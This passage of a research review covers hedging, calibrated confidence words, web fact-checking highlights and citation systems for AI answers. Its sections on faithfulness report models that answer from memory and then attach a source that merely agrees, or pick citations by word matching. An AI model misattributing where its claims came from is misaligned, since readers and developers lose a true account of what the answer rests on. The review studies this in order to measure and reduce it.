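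The method works less well where errors are rare. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, 86% of Mistral's claims were already correct. Training removed 2.5 wrong claims per answer but also 6.6 correct ones, and about 45% of the hedges were applied to facts the model could state correctly when asked directly. Detectors that highlight errors produce false alarms for the same reason when the text has few errors.

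Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate the biographies. Readers found them most helpful when about 20% of the claims in the training examples were hedged, and noticeably less helpful at 60%. A hedge like "I am not sure when she was born" is severe because it leaves out the model's best guess, whereas Kim and colleagues' hedged answers still included one.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

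In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the model's guess and attach a degree of confidence to it. They judge a text by whether readers can use it to give well-calibrated answers to related questions.

They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised these in one paragraph, turning the frequency of each claim into words or a percentage, and Llama learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. Llama's reward was

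$$R = \ln p_{\text{reader}}(\text{right answer})$$

This is the logarithmic score from pretraining, applied to the reader's belief. Suppose the model's best guess at the year of Mary Anning's plesiosaur is right 60% of the time and its second guess is right the other 40%. If the text states only the first guess, without hedging, the reader might give that year 97% and the other 3%. The average reward is then 0.6 ln 0.97 + 0.4 ln 0.03, or −1.42. If the text gives the two years 60% and 40% and the reader adopts those probabilities, the average is −0.67. This reward therefore favors expressing the model's uncertainty, the reverse of the incentive in ordinary preference training.

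Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of Llama versions trained only to be accurate, and the model was at least as accurate as those versions. This held for both human and simulated readers, whom the researchers had told to ignore what they already knew. The simulated readers' forecasts were also better calibrated on science questions, which the model had not been trained on. Readers were about as well calibrated with the model's text as with GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got far more facts right.

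The model's biography of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula 1 cars, shows the limits of hedging. It gives 75% confidence that Byrne worked for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and lists his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader who takes the hedge seriously would still choose between two wrong countries. The only claim marked as certain is that Byrne had a profound impact on the sport, which is too vague to be of much use. Band and colleagues attribute some of the model's accuracy on biographies to such imprecise claims.

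### Making a claim vaguer until it is safe

A model can also be vague on purpose. If it can't settle on a year for Anning's plesiosaur, it can write that she found it "in the 1820s", which is true and needs no hedge. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a procedure for doing this. The procedure samples 100 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and starts with the most common group. It then adds other groups in order of similarity. For example, if the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers all the answers so far and, ideally, none of the others.

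A set of questions with known answers determines how many of the samples the claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen rate. The statistics resemble those that Mohri and Hashimoto use to delete doubtful claims, but this method weakens the claims instead. The model first answered that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kiev, which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine", was still wrong, but the third, "a major cultural centre of Ukraine", was right.

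When its answers were vague enough, Llama 3 8B made fewer errors on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which answered 38% of the questions correctly. The comparison favors the smaller model because the researchers counted any statement consistent with the right answer as correct. In their example, the largest city in the United States is described as "a coastal city", which is true of New York but doesn't answer the question. They also found that the answers contained steadily less information as accuracy rose.

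Readers can't tell that "in the 1820s" replaced a doubtful year, so a vague claim doesn't prompt them to check it. Like other methods based on repeated answers, this method also misses errors that the model makes every time. The summaries that Band and colleagues use in their first stage have the same limitation.

### What people understand by "likely"

Even a well-placed hedge can convey the wrong degree of doubt. In a survey that *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces, the median probability people assigned to "likely" was 70%, with a spread of 11 points either way, and to "unlikely" 20%, with a spread of 15. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several such studies and puts "very likely" at 85%, "likely" at 66% and "maybe" at 45%.

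Models don't always interpret these phrases as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others. A later article on this research, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% where a person understands about 65%. The models agreed with people on extremes such as "impossible" and differed most on words like "maybe". Their estimates also shifted when a prompt changed from "he" to "she" or from English to Chinese.

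A model's prior beliefs can also affect how it interprets a hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models interpreted a speaker's "likely" partly according to whether they found the statement itself plausible, an effect much stronger than in people. A hedge may therefore change strength when one AI system summarises another's report.

### Hedges compared with colours and percentages

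Hedges have practical advantages over other marks. They remain when text is copied, printed or read aloud, so they work in a voice assistant or a screen reader, unlike a red background. A phrase such as "I'm not sure when" also identifies the doubtful detail, and programmers complained that colours did not. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges improved people's accuracy, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues found that word-level colours on medical answers increased agreement with the AI without helping people find its errors.

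Percentages are more precise than verbal hedges and easier to correct, since a developer can recalibrate them without changing the text. If a model misuses "probably", the developer has to retrain it or rewrite its sentences. Readers also can't turn hedges off, as they could with colour highlighting.

The greater danger is a chatbot that hedges every medical reply, because this would encourage people to read each hedge as a disclaimer, which gives them little reason to check that particular answer. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability, to protect its credibility or because of a rule against giving medical advice.

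A developer could avoid some of these problems by having software compute a confidence score, calibrate it, and choose from a few fixed phrases, much as Steyvers and colleagues did with three. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* notes that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as standard scales. The prose would be more repetitive, but readers would have to learn only five phrases.

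## Checking an answer against the web: Google's green and orange highlights

Searching the web for each statement can reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, if the right answer is online and the search finds it. Marks and hedges based on the model's own confidence can't reveal such a mistake. In 2023 Google gave ordinary users of its chatbot, Bard, a button that checked answers against the web, and it kept the button when Bard became Gemini.

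The check ran only when a user pressed "Double-check response". Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, another entry in the company's library of design examples, lists the progress messages shown before the coloured highlights appeared: "Searching on Google", "Evaluating Gemini's statements" and "Preparing results". In an article from the Bard period, reposted as techyes' *Google bard ai fact checking*, Google's Jack Krawczyk explains that the check wasn't automatic because people also used Bard for things that don't need fact-checking, such as poems and draft emails.

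### What the colours meant

On its help page, Google defined the highlights like this:

| Highlight | Google's explanation |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search "found content that's likely similar to the statement" |
| Orange | It found "content that's likely different from the statement, or it didn't find relevant content" |
| None | There is "not enough information to evaluate" the statement, or it isn't meant as a fact |

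Orange therefore covered both statements that a page contradicted, which are probably wrong if the page is reliable, and statements that no page mentioned, which may just be obscure. A true detail from an out-of-print book could get the same colour as a wrong date. Users had to click the statement to learn more, and even then Google supplied a link only "if available".

The difference between orange and no highlight was also unclear, since "didn't find relevant content" and "not enough information" sound much the same. Unhighlighted text could also be an opinion or something the check had skipped. The check skipped code and some tables, so a wrong figure in a table could stay unmarked.

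A green highlight did not show where the answer came from. Google warned that the linked page was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". This can be an advantage, because a page that Gemini copied from will match the answer even if both are wrong, whereas a separate page is at least a second source. But green meant only that the search had found similar content, so the souvenir shop's page could have turned the false claim about Gustave Eiffel green.

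Google seems to have dropped the feature in 2026. In May, its index of Gemini help pages still listed one on viewing sources and double-checking responses. By October that page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and didn't mention double-checking. It now describes a "Sources" button that opens a list of links related to parts of the answer, without colours to show whether the linked pages agree with it. This is not conclusive, because help pages can change before or after the product does.

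Neither version of the page gives a figure for how often the highlights were right. The best available evidence comes from published systems that work similarly.

### One claim, step by step

The best-known of these is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to score language models. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes up to five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. The model then judges whether the combined results support the claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to judge.

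The false claim that Mary Anning found the ichthyosaur's skull is a good test, because methods based on the model's own confidence missed it. This is how a search-based check might go, with invented queries and results:

| Step | A good outcome | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | "As a child, Mary Anning found the skull of an ichthyosaur" | "Mary Anning found an ichthyosaur", which leaves out the error |
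| Write a query | "who found the Lyme Regis ichthyosaur skull" | "Mary Anning finds ichthyosaur skull", which favours pages that repeat the mistake |
| Retrieve pages | A museum page: Joseph found the skull, and Mary found the rest | A children's page: Mary found the whole animal |
| Judge support | Not supported | Supported, because the page mentions Mary, a skull and an ichthyosaur |

An error in one step can be enough to make the result wrong. If the extracted claim leaves out the skull, the check will confirm a statement that the answer never made, even if the searching and judging are perfect.

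Real checks fail in similar ways. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) examined 135 claims that its own checker, a relative of SAFE, had got wrong. In 30 cases the evidence was missing, incomplete or inaccurate. For example, one page gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct figure was 427. In 16 cases the model relied on something false it had learned in training, and 4 claims needed expert knowledge of a science such as astronomy. The model reasoned badly in 18 cases and was too strict in 8, for example by treating "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" and "Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games. Another 15 claims were open to debate, including one about how fortune cookies reached San Francisco.

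The remaining 44 cases, about a third, came from faults in the test data. Some "claims" were just a name, some were too vague to check, and some apparently had the wrong label. Error rates measured on such data will make a checker look somewhat worse than it is.

Half-familiar facts can be harder to check than obscure ones. Zheng and colleagues' checker rates its confidence in each claim before deciding whether to search. Its final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence ones and 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that broad searches on half-familiar subjects bring up confusing pages. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He won the 1921 prize, which was presented in 1922, and pages on the subject mention both years.

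The last step can go wrong even when the evidence is the same. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, had two automatic judges assess 2,000 claims. One found 28.8% of them unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. If a highlighter used one of these judges, the number of warnings readers saw would depend heavily on which one the developer picked.

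### How often the checks are wrong

Xie and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three sets of claims that people had already labelled:

| Test set | False claims caught | True claims rejected | "False" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 77% | 12% | 66% |
| FELM-WK | 60% | 20% | 72% |
| BingCheck | 60% | 10% | 71% |

Between 24% and 46% of the claims in these sets were false. At the rates in the top row, only about one in nine "false" verdicts would be correct in an answer where 2% of the claims are false. False alarms therefore remain a problem in mostly accurate text, even when claims are checked against the web.

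Searching the web also didn't always help. When Xie and colleagues turned off web search in their own checker, GPT-4o did about as well from memory on FELM-WK and BingCheck, which probably contain mostly common knowledge. On FacTool-QA, it caught 54% of false claims without search and 71% with it. A web check is most useful for facts that the model doesn't know well.

Zheng and colleagues got a worse result for SAFE on another set, FaStFact-Bench, where it accepted 66% of the unsupported claims. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because an unsupported claim can still be true. Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than SAFE and did no searching, accepted 42% in the same test. Zheng and colleagues' own checker, a small model trained for the task, accepted 36%. Both also did better than SAFE on a score that counts wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly accepted ones, so they weren't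 simply rejecting more of everything.

### What a check costs

Checking 559 claims with SAFE and GPT-4o took more than four and a half hours and cost $9.27, or about 30 seconds and 1.7 cents per claim. At that rate, checking a short biography with 34 claims would cost 56 cents and take 17 minutes if the software checked one claim at a time, which is longer than most readers would wait for highlights.

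Most of the savings since then have come from searching less. Xie and colleagues' checker searches only when the model is unsure. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it checked the same 559 claims for 34 cents, though it missed more of the false ones on two of the three sets. Zheng and colleagues' checker groups related claims and keeps notes on what it has found, so one search can settle several claims. It averaged about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

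Judging a claim is cheap once the evidence has been found. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $149.82 for judging 27,751 medical claims, or about half a cent each. Web searches cost more, making up about two-thirds of the estimated cost of checking an article in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, but checking it cost more than 20 cents. Companies that run their own search engine presumably pay less, but checking every answer automatically would still take a lot of extra computation, and many users never asked for the check.

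### Arena's two claim checkers

Arena (2026), a website where people compare AI models' answers and vote for the better one, was testing a "Verify Claims" button in February 2026. Several models assess each claim in an answer, and the reader sees where they agree or disagree and a percentage for how likely the claim is to be accurate. Clicking a claim shows each model's reasoning. Arena's description doesn't mention a web search, so the button, like other comparisons between models, may miss a mistake that all the models have learned.

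A larger system that Arena built later in 2026 to rank models by accuracy as well as popularity does search the web. Software extracts the claims from a sample of answers and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. It would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old", whether or not it is true, but not "The current president is doing a good job" or a detail about a character in a made-up story. A group of AI search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using claims of known accuracy. This gives a graded score instead of Google's two colours.

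The system has processed more than 2 million claims. It rated 87% of claims true in ordinary chats and 89% in chats where the models could search the web. These figures are the checker's own estimates, and Arena gives no error rate for it. If they are roughly right, about one of the nearly ten claims in a typical answer with web access is false.

Arena also found that accuracy was only weakly related to how people voted. Voters often can't tell which of two answers has the facts right, or don't take the time to check. In the rankings, an answer that makes no checkable claims ties with an accurate one and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena relies on human votes to keep models from winning by saying nothing useful.

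### Which colours people like

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared six designs for showing a system's scores. They ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text they were to treat as correct. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, with an answer that was about half wrong. The second used a medical question or one about human resources.

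The designs came in three styles. One coloured everything on a scale from red for doubtful to green for reliable. Another coloured only the parts that scored below a cut-off, and the third added numbers and coloured underlines. Each style had a version that marked whole phrases and one that marked single words or names. Participants rated their trust in the system and how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy, both from 1 to 7. In the second experiment they also ranked all the designs, with 1 as the best:

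| Design | Trust, first and second experiment | Ease of checking, first and second experiment | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63, 2.75 | 4.29, 4.81 | 5.14 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31, 3.67 | 4.74, 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22, 3.38 | 4.53, 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21, 3.55 | 4.38, 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Every word coloured | 3.62, 3.34 | 4.72, 4.23 | 3.94 |
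| Only doubtful words coloured | 3.49, 3.18 | 4.88, 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Words with numbers | 3.54, 2.94 | 4.32, 3.57 | 5.16 |

People clearly preferred having every phrase coloured. It is less certain that this made checking easier, because the advantage over plain text was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Marks on single words did well in the first experiment and badly in the second, perhaps because the later answers had more of them. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked words or names, and the one about human resources had 39.

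Nearly all the designs raised trust, even though the answers were full of mistakes. Do and colleagues' explanation is that most participants had already noticed that the plain answer was inaccurate, and trusted the system more once it pointed out the errors. The few who had thought the answer accurate (17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second) trusted it less afterwards. Both changes would be sensible, but such small groups are weak evidence, and unusually high or low first ratings tend to move back towards the average anyway.

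Participants in Do and colleagues' study rated designs, always starting with plain text. They never had to decide which statements to accept, and the study did not measure whether they caught more errors. The scores were also unrealistically good, because the researchers set them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the answer with a correct version.

### Hiding doubtful statements instead

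A companion study, *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), did test people's judgement. Do and Geyer showed 148 of their company's employees ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the claims were false, according to human labels from the FActScore study. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions, with a link to the Wikipedia page. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct.

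In the example sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", the part about the move is wrong. Participants saw the sentence unmarked, with the wrong part in orange, with the right part in blue, with the wrong part replaced by "[..]", or with a vaguer ending about moving "to another country in the 1950s". A language model wrote the vague versions, and the researchers corrected them.

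| Version | Right judgements | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Readers made significantly better judgements when false statements were hidden, in either of the two ways, than when they saw orange highlights. They also trusted those two versions more than any of the others. Their judgements were worse with orange highlights than with plain text, though that difference could be chance. This is still surprising because the highlights were based on human labels, so someone who rejected everything in orange and accepted the rest should have been right nearly every time. Perhaps readers took orange to mean "uncertain" rather than "wrong", or relied on the colours instead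 of opening the link, but the difference in link use could also be chance.

The test probably favoured hiding, because the false statements that participants had to judge came from the original biographies and were missing from the shortened versions. A participant who couldn't find a statement there had good reason to call it incorrect, even without knowing anything about the person.

Real checkers also make mistakes that were mostly absent from these labels. The biographies averaged about 15 false claims and 19 true ones. At the error rates Xie and colleagues measured for SAFE, software that removed every rejected claim would delete two to four true claims and leave three to six false ones. Readers would trust the edited text more, though its remaining errors would be unmarked.

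## Attaching citations: from GopherCite to Anthropic's Citations feature

Google's highlights linked a statement to a page that the search found after Gemini had written its answer. Other developers have tried to link each claim to an exact passage while the model is writing, so that a reader needs to check only a sentence or two.

### GopherCite: an answer and a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that cites sources for its answers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The software passes a question to Google Search and gives the model text from the results. The model then writes a short claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. Asked about Scooby-Doo, it answers "A Great Dane dog" and quotes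 a sentence about the cartoon's cast. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't invent or alter it.

The training went in a loop:

1. People saw a question with two answers and their quotations. They judged whether each answer was plausible, whether its quotation supported it, and which answer they preferred.
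2. The researchers trained Gopher to imitate the answers that people had found both plausible and supported. For the first round they prompted the original Gopher with a few examples, collected tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 good ones.
3. They trained a smaller reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict people's preferences. Like the raters, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the page.
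4. They trained the model further to write answers that the reward model scored highly, and had people rate the results.

The researchers went through this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need an explanation. They then tested GopherCite on 115 questions of the first kind and 121 of the second. These are the shares of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

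| Training and choice of answer | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| With reward training, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Imitation only, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| With reward training, best of 64 or 16 answers | 75% | 67% |

In the last two rows, the model wrote many answers and the software showed the one the reward model scored highest. This selection helped more than the reward training did. On the factual questions, raters accepted 84% of reference answers that people had written and paired with a Wikipedia paragraph, so GopherCite came close to matching the human answers.

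The reward model's score also worked as a confidence score for the whole answer. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the lowest-scoring 30% of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. If it answered 100 factual questions, 80 answers would be good and 20 bad. Declining 30 of them would remove 13 of the bad answers but also 17 of the good ones.

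A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59% of answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages such answers, because hardly any page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a truthful answer has little to quote. Other true claims can't be supported by a short quotation. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would take a list of every president's occupations.

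### Anthropic's pointers to sentences

Anthropic launched its Citations feature for Claude on 23 January 2025, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Introduces a Citations Feature for Claude*. Developers send documents with a question and get an answer with references to exact passages. Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, describes how software first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite. Claude then writes its answer in blocks and can attach to each claim a pointer to one or more consecutive sentences. The software copies the text at that location, so Claude never writes the quotation itself.

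The documentation's sample document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the colours, Claude writes that the grass is green, with a pointer to characters 0 to 20, and that the sky is blue, with a pointer to characters 20 to 36. For PDFs the pointers give page numbers. Developers can also divide a document themselves, for example into the entries of a list. Claude can't cite images, scanned pages without readable text, or a document's title.

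An older version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version omits that sentence, but a separate Anthropic guide for developers still states that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. This promise only means that the quoted text exists. If Claude wrote that the grass is blue and cited a passage that didn't say so, the pointer would be valid and the quotation exact, but the passage wouldn't support the claim. Claims can also lack a citation. The documentation tells developers who extract data from a document to check that each item has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither.

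Anthropic (2025) reported that in its own tests the feature beat most versions that developers had built themselves, "increasing recall accuracy by up to 15%". Endex, which makes AI tools for financial firms, told Anthropic that invented sources and formatting faults had fallen from 10% to 0%, as one would expect when software copies the quotation. Neither figure measures the share of cited passages that support their claims. The programmer Simon Willison regards the feature as fairly robust protection against invented details, since users can confirm that a quotation came from the documents. Users still have to compare the quotation with Claude's sentence to see whether it supports the claim.

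### Writing from numbered passages

A developer can also get citations by numbering the sources and asking the model to cite them by number. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced the ALCE benchmark. For each question, software retrieves 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web and puts the best five, numbered, into the prompt. Two worked examples show the model how to put the right numbers after each sentence.

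ALCE measures citation recall and precision automatically, counting sentences instead of claims. A second model reads all the passages a sentence cites and judges whether together they imply it. People checking the same material agreed with these judgements 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. According to Schreieder and colleagues, nine later studies had reused the benchmark by 2025.

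The researchers compared three ways of getting cited answers from the ChatGPT of 2023. In the table, "content" is the share of expected facts or points that the answer included, and "recall" is citation recall:

| Method | Factual questions: content, recall | Why and how questions: content, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Write from five numbered passages | 40%, 74% | 12%, 51% |
| Do this four times, keep the best-cited answer | 40%, 85% | 11%, 69% |
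| Write from memory, then find a passage for each sentence | 38%, 27% | 19%, 16% |

The 85% in the second row is inflated because the software chose the best answer using the same automatic score that produced this figure. When people judged a sample of these answers to factual questions, recall rose only from 75% to 79%.

The third row shows why it is hard to add citations after an answer is written. On why and how questions, ChatGPT covered more of the expected points from memory than when it was given the retrieved passages, some of which were irrelevant and interfered with its answers. But the answers it wrote from memory often didn't resemble any of those passages, so the software had nothing suitable to cite.

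### Writing first, then changing the text to fit

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) deals with this mismatch by revising the text. A language model reads a finished passage and writes questions that cover everything in it. Software searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant stretch of four sentences from the results. The model then compares this evidence with the passage's answer to the question, and edits the passage only if they disagree. The software attaches up to five pieces of evidence to the revised text.

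One sample passage in the model's instructions states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The question is "How often do your nostrils switch?", the evidence gives about two hours, and the edit changes only the number.

RARR modestly raised the share of sentences that people could fully attribute to the evidence. The share rose from 35% to 43% for factual passages by Google's PaLM model, from 25% to 32% for PaLM's step-by-step reasoning, and from 13% to 28% for replies by LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. At least 90% of the edited passages completely kept their original intent. An older editing system reached 48% on the factual passages, but it often cut them to a single sentence and kept the intent of only 16%.

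Some of RARR's edits introduced errors. One passage correctly stated that *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page advertising reruns on another channel, MeTV, and changed the network. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. It also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, so a reader could think the attached sources support more of the text than they do.

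The wording of the search matters here too. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence found a page with the same claim, but a search for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer page stating that South Carolina had overtaken California.

### Data fields, deleted passages and training text

SymGen (2023) is a method for writing about structured data, such as the record of a basketball game. The model receives the record and writes a report with field names in place of values, such as "home_points" where the home side's score should go. Software replaces each name with its value and links the value to its place in the record. The model can't miscopy a figure, but it can choose the wrong field. If it uses "home_points" for the visitors' score, the sentence can be false even though the number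 matches the record.

ContextCite works out which sources mattered by taking them away. The model first writes its answer from the documents as usual. Software then deletes random selections of the source sentences or passages, and each time measures how likely the model still is to write the same statement. From these measurements it fits a simple sum:

$$\text{likelihood score} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

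Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if the software has deleted it, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ estimates how much source $i$ contributes. The fit pushes most weights to zero, and the software cites the sources with the largest weights. The model doesn't have to generate the citations itself, but the method needs the model's probabilities and a lot of computation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used 64 random deletions per claim when they ran ContextCite for *Cited but Unused*.

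A model also draws on its training text, which none of these methods cites. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argued in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that models should point users to the parts of their training data that back up an answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does something close to this for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public. It looks for long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have seen the phrase, but not that it learned the claim from that document or that the document is right. A fact that the model has reworded may produce no match.

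### Claims from memory with a source attached

A model given documents can still answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the model received the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

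They tested Command R+, a model the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not a claim, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words.

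In cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the percentages describe documents altered for the test, not ordinary citations. The test is good evidence that the model chose many citations by shallow matching, though it doesn't show how often the model had written the claim itself from memory.

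Abbas and colleagues measured that more directly. They replaced a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. For example, if every passage now dates Mary Anning's plesiosaur to 1850 but the model still writes 1823, the year came from memory. In six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible the false number is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model gave both numbers and flagged a problem with the source.

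In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic support checker could not tell the two groups apart. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. That would be true in ordinary use, but here the researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so a good checker should have noticed that the source contradicted the claim. The result may reflect a weak checker as much as a limit of support checking itself.

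van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, for *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones changed its decision to cite. A match between the name in the question and the same name in the document mattered a great deal. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that answering and citing can run as partly separate processes.

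### Whether this matters to someone checking a claim

There is a good case that a reader checking one claim doesn't need to know whether the cited source led the model to its answer. The reader can see whether the page states the claim, and the page's reliability doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. Shaier and colleagues take this view and require only that a citation support the answer, even if the source was not the reason for it. Menick and colleagues likewise did not try to guarantee that GopherCite's quotations had caused its answers. People often work this way too, writing down something they know and then looking up a reference.

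However, a model can also choose a source because it agrees with what the model would have written anyway. Suppose a search returns five pages on Anning's plesiosaur, of which four date it to 1823 and one wrongly dates it to 1828. A model that relied on the pages would probably write 1823. A model that writes 1828 from memory can cite the fifth page, and a reader who opens it will find the claim confirmed. The reader can't tell that the model also received four pages that contradict it.

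Faithfulness matters more to readers who don't open the link. They take the citation as a sign that the answer reflects the documents, which may be newer than the model's training data or specific to their company. If a firm shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that answers from memory may still write 30 and cite the new policy, a mistake that anyone who opened the policy would see. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine the documents can be so complex that even someone who reads them can't easily tell whether they support the answer.

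On balance, a reader who finds the claim on a reliable cited page loses little if the model never used that page, unless other sources disagree. For the developer of a system that is supposed to answer from particular documents, a claim the model made from memory is a warning sign even if the documents support it, because the system may ignore them when they change.

### Marking what comes from memory

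One response is to stop requiring a source for every statement. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for grading citations, puts statements that rest purely on the model's memory in a separate category, because no retrieved source could properly support them. Earlier benchmarks either penalised or rewarded such statements without distinguishing them. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately grades whether the answer is right, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

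Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine citations with confidence marks in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. Their model must give each reference as either a word-for-word extract from a document or a passage recited from memory with a confidence score. One of their questions is which Olivia Rodrigo album includes both "vampire" and "obsessed", and the retrieved documents cover only one of the two songs. An ordinary system would have to decline or guess, but this one can quote a document for that song and recite what it has learned about the other, with a confidence score.

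The model first reviews the documents, then what it knows itself, then lists its references and writes the answer. To teach it suitable scores, the researchers had it write several passages from memory about each training question and calculated

$$\text{target confidence} = \frac{\text{passages that contain the right answer}}{\text{all passages}}$$

If seven passages out of ten contain the right answer, the target is 0.7. Unlike the frequency scores for biographies, this target counts only right answers, so it would be 0 for a model that always wrongly credits Mary Anning with finding the skull. It is less certain whether the model then gives low confidence to its consistent mistakes on new questions. Shen and colleagues report considerable improvements on all their measures, including citation recall and the calibration of the scores.

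The model itself applies the label "from memory", and a model can quote a document it did not rely on. Abbas and colleagues therefore tried to detect memory-based claims without relying on the label. The best signals compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the documents, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. Checking whether a source supported the claim scored 0.51. ContextCite, which was not designed for this purpose, also scored 0.51 on the one model Abbas and colleagues tried it on.

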